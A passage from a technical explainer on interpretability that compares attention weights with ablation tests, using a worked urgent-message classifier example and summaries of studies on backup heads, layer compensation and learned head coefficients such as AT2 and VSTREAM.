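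The second and third classifiers can even have the same contributions. Suppose in both, the subject line and the body have a mean token score of 3 and the footer has 0. Each message then has a score of 0.40 × 3 + 0.40 × 3 = 2.4. Removing either the subject line or the body lowers the score to 1.2/0.6 = 2.0, and removing both lowers it to 0. If the second company's threshold is 1.5 and the third's is 2.2, these scores produce the last two rows of the table. The classifiers differ only in their thresholds, which don't appear in any table of attention or contributions.

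The interaction in the score is 2.4 − (0.4 + 0.4) = +1.6 for both classifiers, but their interactions in flips have opposite signs, so the analyst needs to measure the interaction in both the score and flips.

The choice of replacement also affects the result here. If the second company's analyst zeroed the subject line's value vectors instead of deleting the words, the score would fall to 1.2, below the threshold of 1.5, so every decision would flip and the analyst would miss the redundancy. Deletion is better for testing whether the classifier would flag a message sent without a subject line, because it gives the classifier exactly that input.

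Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of parts grows. Three parts have 7 combinations, but 20 have more than a million. Testing only the 190 pairs would miss cases in which any one of three parts is enough on its own. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term overdetermination for cases where several causes are each sufficient, and describes them as the main obstacle to explaining networks through ablation.

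*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of tests by first removing a component known to be important and then retesting every other component. At the second company, removing the subject line or the footer from an intact message changes nothing. Once the body is gone, removing the subject line flips every decision, while removing the footer flips none. The paper also proves that a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

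One test of the method used attention heads in GPT-2 and sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally play a large part in producing the right name. Removing all three reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

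### Compensation by later layers

The backup heads show that a model can compensate for damage to its parts, even if the input contains no redundant information. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one layer at a time and recorded how much every later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's top answer.

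Removing an attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the score of the top answer also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, these changes together made up for about 70% of the lost support, so removing a layer that directly adds 10 units to an answer's score would lower the final score by only about 3. Researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

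Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components were already counteracting the removed one before the ablation, although the word "compensate" suggests that they switch on afterward. Suppose one component adds 10 to a score and a later one responds by subtracting 7, for a total of 3. If the first component is removed, the later one has nothing to respond to and subtracts nothing, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The later component seems to have made up for a loss of 7, but it is following the same rule as before.

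They tested this idea on four language models that judge whether statements are true, changing the strength of the signal in one or two important neurons. The contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line, whereas they should have stayed flat and then jumped if those components switched on only after a loss. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these worked against the signal. Lines fitted to the results at three strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between fairly well. But the researchers chose components linked to words for truth and falsehood, and most of their evidence comes from this task, so backups that switch on only after a loss may exist elsewhere.

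*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten attention heads from a language model one at a time. Backup heads contributed more, and the heads that had worked against the removed ones gradually stopped doing so. Cutting only the direct connections from the ten heads to the backup heads didn't produce the same backup response, so blocking a connection can give a different result from removing a component.

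Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The correction grew stronger when they amplified the previous layer's output. When they removed that output, the next layer often added something in the same direction instead, mainly in the model's earlier layers. They caution that such an extreme change puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

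Classifiers for tabular data can also recover from a skipped layer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested several tabular models and found that skipping a layer sometimes caused a large immediate drop in performance that had mostly disappeared by the final layer. In one of the models, TabPFN 2.5, performance typically didn't recover after an early layer was skipped.

Compensation matters most for claims about a model's parts. A head may have been important even if removing it changes little, because other parts of the model can compensate for its loss. This is less of a problem for claims about the input. When the analyst deletes a subject line, the whole classifier processes the shortened message, and any compensation is part of how it would treat such a message in real use.

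### Controls

All 100 messages in the example were flagged before the test, so a removal can only flip them to "not urgent", and even removing arbitrary text will produce some flips. The analyst should include messages that the classifier didn't flag, and compare each removal with random removals of the same size. The subject line has 10 tokens, so the comparison should remove 10 consecutive tokens from elsewhere in the message, perhaps 50 times at different positions. If these removals flipped 15% of decisions on average and removing the subject line flipped 40%, only the difference of 25 percentage points would be specific to the subject line.

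Removals of the same size can do different amounts of damage, so it also helps to remove something unrelated that disrupts the model just as much. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did about as much damage as the three heads they were studying. When they removed the original three, their method ranked a backup head above another head 94% of the time. When they removed the 16 best-matched sets instead, it did so 40% of the time, which is worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of those particular heads, not to damage in general. In the message test, the analyst could remove a sentence from the body that has nothing to do with deadlines but whose removal disrupts the text just as much.

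The analyst should also repeat the test with at least two kinds of ablation, such as deleting the subject line and replacing it with one from another message. Basu and Chakraborty recommend treating any disagreement between the results as uncertainty.

The analyst should keep every message's scores before and after each removal, and give an interval for each flip rate. If 40 of 100 decisions flip, the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 50%. If none of the 100 flip, as with the footer, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. A company that flags 10,000 messages a month could then have up to 300 whose flag depends on the footer.

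## Reading attribution and ablation together

In the urgent-message classifier, the subject line, body and footer receive 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 of the attention on average, and deleting them one at a time flips 40%, 40% and 0% of the decisions. Both measures rank the parts in the same order, but this doesn't confirm the attention table. In the 20 messages with two deadlines, the subject line and body each receive 0.40 of the attention, yet deleting either one alone flips no decisions.

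### Making a prediction before the ablation

Attribution scores usually take much less computation than ablations, so it makes sense to use the scores to decide what to ablate. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) scores the attention heads of translation models with gradients, and the scores correlate with the results of modifying the heads directly. The gradient method needs over 96% less computation, which made it possible to study 50 phenomena across four models. The comparison with direct modification justifies using the scores in cases where the heads were not modified.

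The analyst should write down the expected result before running the ablation, because almost any result is easy to explain afterwards. If deleting the subject line flips many decisions, the analyst can say that the attention table was right, and if it flips few, that the body stood in for the subject line. A useful prediction specifies which part will be deleted, in which messages, what will replace it and how large the effect will be, so that the result can show the prediction to be wrong. For example, the analyst might predict that deleting a part will flip the decision in every message where that part has at least 0.40 of the attention, and in no others.

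The next step is to delete each part of each message separately and set the result next to that part's attention in the same message. With three parts and 100 messages, this gives 300 comparisons:

| Attention on the deleted part | Decision flips | Decision stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.40 | 80 | 40 |
| Below 0.40 | 0 | 180 |

The prediction is right in 260 of 300 cases (87%), while predicting that nothing ever flips would be right in 73%. All 40 errors come from the 20 messages with two deadlines, where the prediction fails for both the subject line and the body. An analyst who had already found the three groups of messages would see this by making a separate table for each.

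### Four possible outcomes

Each comparison combines a high or low score with a large or small effect. None of the four combinations has only one explanation:

| Score | Effect of removal | Explanations still open | Test that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The decision depends on the information in the part, or removing it disrupts the model in some other way | Swap in the same part from another input, and compare with random removals of the same size |
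| High | Small | Another part supplies the same information, the model knows it from training, or the part adds much the same to every input | Remove several parts together, remove all the context, and compare the part's contribution across inputs |
| Low | Large | The part has a small weight but a high token score, its information arrives through other positions, or its removal makes the input unfamiliar | Compute contributions, block attention to the part in chosen layers, and try another replacement |
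| Low | Small | The model doesn't use the part, keeps it as a backup, or uses it only in rare inputs | Remove it again after removing the main part, and read the inputs with the largest effects |

The analyst has to choose the cut-offs in advance, with random removals as the yardstick for a large effect.

A high score with a small effect is especially easy to misread. One explanation for a small effect is that the model already knows what the passage says, and *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) turns this explanation into a rule. It adapts AttriBoT, a method that estimates how much the probability of a model's answer falls when one passage is removed from the context. It sets negative effects to zero, then divides each effect by the sum of all the effects. A passage whose share is below 1/k, where k is the number of passages, is labeled as knowledge the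 model already has.

Suppose two of three passages state the same fact. Removing either one alone lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.1, while removing the third passage lowers it by 1.0. Each duplicate's share of the total drop is about 0.08, far below 1/3, so the rule attributes both to the model's own knowledge. But removing one duplicate may have little effect only because the other is still there. Removing both together would test this.

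### Why matching averages are weak evidence

Three categories have only six possible orders, so a meaningless score without ties would match the ablation order one time in six. In the urgent-message table, the subject line and the body tie in both columns. The columns therefore match only in ranking the footer last, which would happen by chance one time in three.

Matching averages also don't show whether the flips occur in the messages with high attention. The subject line receives 0.70 of the attention in 40 messages, 0.40 in 20 and 0.10 in 40. Deleting it flips the 40 messages where it receives 0.70, so attention and flips correlate at +0.91 across the 100 messages.

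Suppose a second classifier has the same attention as the first in every message and a threshold of 1.5. In the 80 messages with uneven attention, the part with a share of 0.10 has a mean token score of 12, and the other two parts each have a mean of 0.8. The full score is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.92. Deleting the part with a share of 0.10 lowers the score to 0.8 and flips the decision, while deleting either of the others raises the score. In the remaining 20 messages, every token has a score of 2, so no deletion changes the score.

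The second classifier produces the same two columns, with attention of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 and flip rates of 40%, 40% and 0%. But all its flips occur where attention is low, and the correlation for the subject line is −0.91.

The covariance between attention and flips shows how little the averages determine. Over all 300 comparisons, it splits into two parts:

total covariance = covariance of the category averages + average covariance within categories

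This is 0.018 + 0.080 = 0.098 for the original classifier and 0.018 − 0.080 = −0.062 for the second. The category averages give only the 0.018 term, which is the same for both classifiers.

A high correlation within a category isn't enough either. The +0.91 comes from the 80 messages that fit the pattern. In the 20 messages with two deadlines, neither attention nor the result varies, so there is no correlation to compute. A single figure for all 100 messages hides this group, where attention is misleading.

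Real averages can change in a similar way when split. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected cases where a small Qwen3 model chose a wrong token and so failed to follow an instruction. They ran larger models on the same cases and divided the difference between the wrong and right tokens' scores among the parts of the prompt. On average, the attributions moved towards the right token as model size increased. This shift appeared in the cases that the larger models got right, while the attributions in the other cases were nearly the same for all sizes.

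Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the attributions approximately divide up the score difference, and a larger model has corrected the choice exactly when that difference changes sign. Tan and colleagues also found more directly that masking an average of about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough to turn the model away from the wrong token. In mathematics, however, they could not explain a substantial share of the failures, even after tracing the attributions through the layers.

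### Rankings of whole categories

Bissessur, Panagiotaki and De Martini (2025), in *Introspection in Learned Semantic Scene Graph Localisation*, compared rankings for a neural network that recognises places in a simulated office from the objects nearby. They removed every object of one class, such as all the chairs, and measured the loss in accuracy. They also ranked the six classes with four attribution methods, in three runs. The rank correlations between these rankings and the ablation ranking are as follows:

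| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Shapley values | 0.77 | 0.37 | −0.26 |
| Plain gradients | −0.03 | −0.26 | 0.77 |

(The published ablation ranking for run 2 lists the couch twice and omits the computer, so these figures put the computer last.)

Attention agrees best and most consistently. With six classes, a random order would reach 0.71 about 7% of the time. The three runs use the same office, so they add less evidence than three separate tests would.

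The two kinds of ranking also aren't independent. To get a class's attribution, Bissessur and colleagues removed the class and measured how much the scores of all the objects shifted, so both rankings start from the same removal. They then adjusted both results for how common the class is. If this means dividing by the number of objects, the 35 computers and 28 chairs will tend to come last in both rankings even if the unadjusted results are unrelated. A ranking of the classes from rarest to most common, made without using the network, correlates at 0.66 with the attention ranking.

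Their tests on single pairs of places are better evidence. They kept or removed the objects that each method ranked highest and measured the change in the network's output. Integrated gradients did best overall, and attention came second when they selected only a few objects. So for this network, attention is a reasonable guide to the most important objects, which the class rankings alone couldn't establish.

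A category can also combine parts that need separate tests. *LayerCake* found that punctuation receives the most attention in a Llama model's early layers. It then ran an ablation, blocking attention to punctuation, conceptual words or function words in one range of layers at a time, and measured accuracy on a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Blocking punctuation reduced accuracy the most and blocking function words reduced it the least. The early layers were the most sensitive.

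This seems to confirm the attention shares, but the punctuation category includes the opening marker, an attention sink. Removing sinks can make a model collapse, so the marker alone could explain the damage, even if the model hardly used commas and question marks. Blocking the marker and the real punctuation separately would test this. *LayerCake* also measured attention on one set of questions and the effect of blocking attention on another, so it can't compare the two question by question.

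### When attention falls but the effect doesn't

In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) used attention to predict the effect of removing an input, then tested the prediction. They studied eight models that answer questions about pictures by writing out their reasoning. Attention to the picture peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, and it was concentrated in the middle layers. They therefore predicted that removing the picture later in the answer, or only from the last layers, would make little difference.

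To test the first prediction, they removed all visual tokens after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. These are the accuracies, in per cent, for Qwen3-VL-32B:

| Test | Picture kept | Removed at 50 | Removed at 100 | Removed at 200 | Removed at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual logic (LogicVista) | 51.6 | 27.9 | 35.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics (WeMath) | 74.3 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 73.6 | 73.9 |
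| General questions (MMStar) | 62.3 | 56.9 | 60.8 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Visual illusions and false premises (HallusionBench) | 75.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 |

Removing the picture later does less damage, which supports the general trend. But the attention curves have a similar shape on all four tests, while the effects of removal differ widely. Removing the picture at token 100 lowers the score by 16 percentage points on LogicVista and hardly changes it on HallusionBench. Sammani and Deligiannis suggest that logical reasoning needs the picture for longer. An analyst couldn't have predicted the size of the loss from the decline in attention.

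The layer tests show a similar limit. Removing the picture from the last 5 layers of the 36-layer Qwen3-VL-8B raised its accuracy on WeMath from 72.3% to 73.1%. Removing it from the last 10 layers lowered accuracy to 70.5%, and removing it from the last 15 lowered accuracy to 52.1%. These results fit the finding that visual attention is concentrated in the middle layers, but locating the steep drop required the ablation.

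Some of the small effects are weak evidence because the removal hardly took place. InternVL-3.5-8B scored 70.56% on HallusionBench both with the picture kept and with it removed at token 200. The reported reduction in prompt tokens was 0.00%. That figure counts an answer as zero if it ended before the removal or became longer than the original, so few or no answers can have continued without the picture at their usual length. Accuracy can also stay the same if as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Comparing individual answers would reveal both problems.

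Removing visual tokens late also leaves in place the text the model has already written about the picture. If it has written that a triangle has a right angle, it can keep using that fact. A small effect at token 200 therefore shows that the model no longer needs direct access to the picture, though information from the picture may still matter.

### Features with tiny effects of their own

The part under test can also be inside the model. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a network that recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows.

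Sharma chose eight features and the 50 image patches that activated each one most strongly. He suppressed the feature inside the network and, separately, blurred the region of the picture where it was active:

| Change | Average fall in the score for the correct class | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|
| Feature suppressed at its strongest position | 0.007 | 0% |
| Feature suppressed everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
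| One patch blurred | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Patch and its neighbours blurred | 4.503 | 22% |
| Random region of the same kind blurred | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Blurring the regions that the features pick out does about four times as much damage as blurring random ones, so the features are good at finding regions that matter. But the network doesn't depend on any one of the eight features. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for an aircraft is spread over several features and positions, and blurring a region removes many of them at once.

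Suppressing the feature for the fairings under the wing everywhere had one of the smallest effects in Sharma's study, at 0.012, but blurring its region flipped 54% of decisions, more than for any other feature. Across the eight features, the effects of suppression and blurring have a rank correlation of −0.07. The size of one effect therefore doesn't predict the size of the other, and a claim about a region doesn't carry over to the feature used to find it. Sharma proposes suppressing groups of related features, which would test whether they can substitute for each other. With only eight hand-picked features, the study can't show how common this mismatch between suppression and blurring is.

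### Comparing scores within each text

Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, compared scores with effects inside each text instead of averaging first. They asked two language models, Gemma-4-E4B and a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, whether a story's author was in the wrong. In half the prompts, the user added that they thought the author was in the wrong. This suggestion lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, but the researchers found it mentioned in only 113 of 500 answers. Gemma's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.6%, with at least 4 mentions of the suggestion in 500 answers.

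To find where the suggestion acted, the researchers trained a small module that edits a model's internal vectors. With the edits, the model's predictions under one prompt move towards its predictions under the other. They then used integrated gradients to score each token's edit by its share of that shift. For each text, they took the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, switched them off one at a time, and measured the effect.

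The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for the DeepSeek model. Edit size alone had correlations of 0.36 and 0.53 with effect, so the attributions add some information, though less than the first figures might suggest. Choosing five edits for their large scores also makes a correlation easier to find than among ten typical edits.

The highest scores fell on line breaks, indentation, punctuation and the words of the question. Im and colleagues had found this pattern in their editing module, and they treated it as a hypothesis about the original models. To test it, they removed the module, ran each model on one prompt, and replaced its internal vectors at those tokens with the vectors from the other prompt. This reproduced 16.2% of the suggestion's effect on predictions for Gemma and 19.3% for the DeepSeek model. The recovery was 2.3 to 8.1 times as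 large as with random tokens.

These tokens therefore carry part of the suggestion's influence, which few people would have guessed from reading the answers. More than 80% of the effect is still unexplained, and the study covers only one kind of suggestion. Without the last test, the attributions might have supported a much stronger claim about punctuation.

### Learning which attention heads to trust

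The studies so far compute the scores first and check them by ablation afterwards. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the ablations to build the score. Their method, AT2, starts from the observation that some heads attend to text that matters for the output and others attend to apparently unrelated text, so a plain average mixes useful and useless information. AT2 gives each head its own coefficient:

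score of source i = Σ_h θ_h × (attention of head h on source i)

A source is a token, sentence or passage whose influence the user wants to know, and θ_h is the coefficient for head h. The attention figure is the total weight on the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose one head puts 0.8 of its attention on the subject line and 0.2 on the footer, and another does the reverse. The average across the two heads is 0.5 for each part. If their coefficients are 2 and 0, the scores are 1.6 for the subject line and 0.4 for the footer.

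The coefficients come from ablations, in these steps:

1. Take 2,000 example texts with the answers that the model wrote for them.
2. For each example, choose 32 random sets of tokens to remove, where every token has a one-in-two chance of removal. An attention mask hides these tokens from every head in every layer.
3. Record how probable the original answer is after each removal, converted to log-odds.
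4. Predict each result by adding up the scores of the tokens that remain.
5. Adjust the coefficients until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured results.

This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but it only has to be done once. For a new text, AT2 combines the attention weights, which takes less than half the time of a single run.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three language models using two measures: the fall in the answer's log-probability after removing the five highest-scoring sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual results over random removals. AT2 consistently did better than average attention and gradients, and about as well as scores fitted separately to each text from many ablations of that text. Its advantage over average attention was especially large for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients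 learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

They also used AT2 to choose which passages to give a model for questions that require two of them. Dropping the low-scoring passages improved the answers more than choosing passages by average attention did.

The paper's main claim is that AT2 is faithful "at least with respect to representing the effects of ablating sources", but a source that influenced a statement doesn't necessarily support it. A classifier could flag a message as urgent because of a sentence that gives no good reason for urgency, and a high AT2 score for that sentence would still be correct.

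Adding up scores causes a further problem when two parts contain the same information. For the company whose messages all have two deadlines, either of which is enough, the classifier's score is 2.4 for a full message, 2.0 without the subject line or without the body, and 0 without both. If the footer stays in place, the additive scores that best fit these four results are 1.2 each for the subject line and the body. Their sum matches the real fall of 2.4 when both are missing, but each is three times the real fall of 0.4 when only one is missing. An analyst who subtracted 1.2 from 2.4 would expect the score to drop below the threshold of 1.5 and would wrongly predict a decision flip.

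AT2 also needs several heads to choose from. The urgent-message classifier has only one, so AT2 multiplies all its attention weights by the same coefficient. This can't improve the ranking of the parts, except by reversing it.

### The extension to images

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images. Their method, VSTREAM, groups image patches into regions that tend to correspond to objects, blocks of text or parts of a diagram. It then learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each, which takes about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. After that, it can show which regions matter for each step of the reasoning while the model is still writing.

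The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, averaged over five kinds of task:

| Model | Random scores | Average attention | Layer-wise relevance propagation | VSTREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

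Random scores reach about 0.3, so the baseline should be 0.3 rather than zero. This is probably because, when more of the picture remains, random positive scores add up to more and the answer is usually more probable. Averaging attention over heads gains about 0.1 over this baseline, and learning the coefficients gains about 0.4 over it. VSTREAM matches relevance propagation, the method Lapuschkin and colleagues used for their horse pictures, with about a hundredth of the computation.

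The coefficients transfer less well than AT2's. When they were trained on a single kind of task, the correlation was 0.70 to 0.74 on that task and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture of all five kinds removed the gap, so an auditor should check that the training examples cover the inputs in question.

Kang and colleagues also took training examples only from cases the model answered correctly. When the model's reasoning went wrong, the predictions became less accurate about a fifth of the way through. They propose using this decline as an early warning of errors, but it also means that the attributions are least reliable in the cases that matter most to someone investigating an error.

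### What this shows in attention's favour

AT2 and VSTREAM are good evidence that attention weights contain a lot of information about what a model relies on. Both use only attention weights and one learned number per head, without value vectors or gradients, and they predict ablation effects about as well as methods that need much more compute. Much of average attention's failure therefore comes from treating all heads as equally important.

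The result doesn't make an ordinary attention table reliable evidence, because the coefficients that make the weights informative come from tens of thousands of ablations. It also covers only removal by attention mask, and the same scores may be worse at predicting the effect of deleting or rewriting the text. But once a team has learned and checked the coefficients for a model, it can score far more inputs than it could ablate, and save the ablations for inputs where a wrong explanation would do serious harm.

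Attention can help an analyst decide where to look even without any of this. In the urgent-message example, none of the 180 deletions of low-attention parts flipped a decision, so starting with high-attention parts would have found every part whose deletion did. The second classifier, with its reversed pattern, shows that this isn't guaranteed, and the analyst could only find out whether it held by testing some low-attention parts too.

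### A report on the urgent-message classifier

Before writing the report, the analyst needs two more results. Deleting a whole subject line shows that something in it matters, but not that the deadline does. So the analyst deletes only the phrases that state a deadline, which flips all 100 decisions. Deleting other phrases of the same length flips 2. The analyst also replaces each subject line with one from an unflagged message, which flips 38 decisions, close to the 40 from deletion. The report can then say:

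The test covers 100 messages that the current classifier flagged as urgent. On average, 0.40 of its attention went to the subject line, 0.40 to the body and 0.20 to the footer, which contain 10%, 50% and 40% of the tokens. These shares don't show what the decisions depended on. Deleting the subject line flipped 40 decisions (95% interval: 31% to 50%), compared with an average of 15 for deleting 10 consecutive tokens elsewhere. Deleting the body also flipped 40, but the body is half of each message, so there is no good random deletion to compare it with. All these flips occurred in messages whose only deadline was in the deleted part. In the 20 messages with a deadline in both parts, deleting either part alone flipped no decisions and deleting both flipped all 20, so the classifier needed at least one of the two parts, but either would do. Deleting only the deadlines flipped all 100 decisions,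 while deleting other phrases of the same length flipped 2, so the decisions on these messages depended on the deadlines. Deleting the footer flipped none, though the rate in similar messages could be as high as 3%. The test did not include unflagged messages, so it does not show whether adding a deadline is enough to make the classifier flag one.
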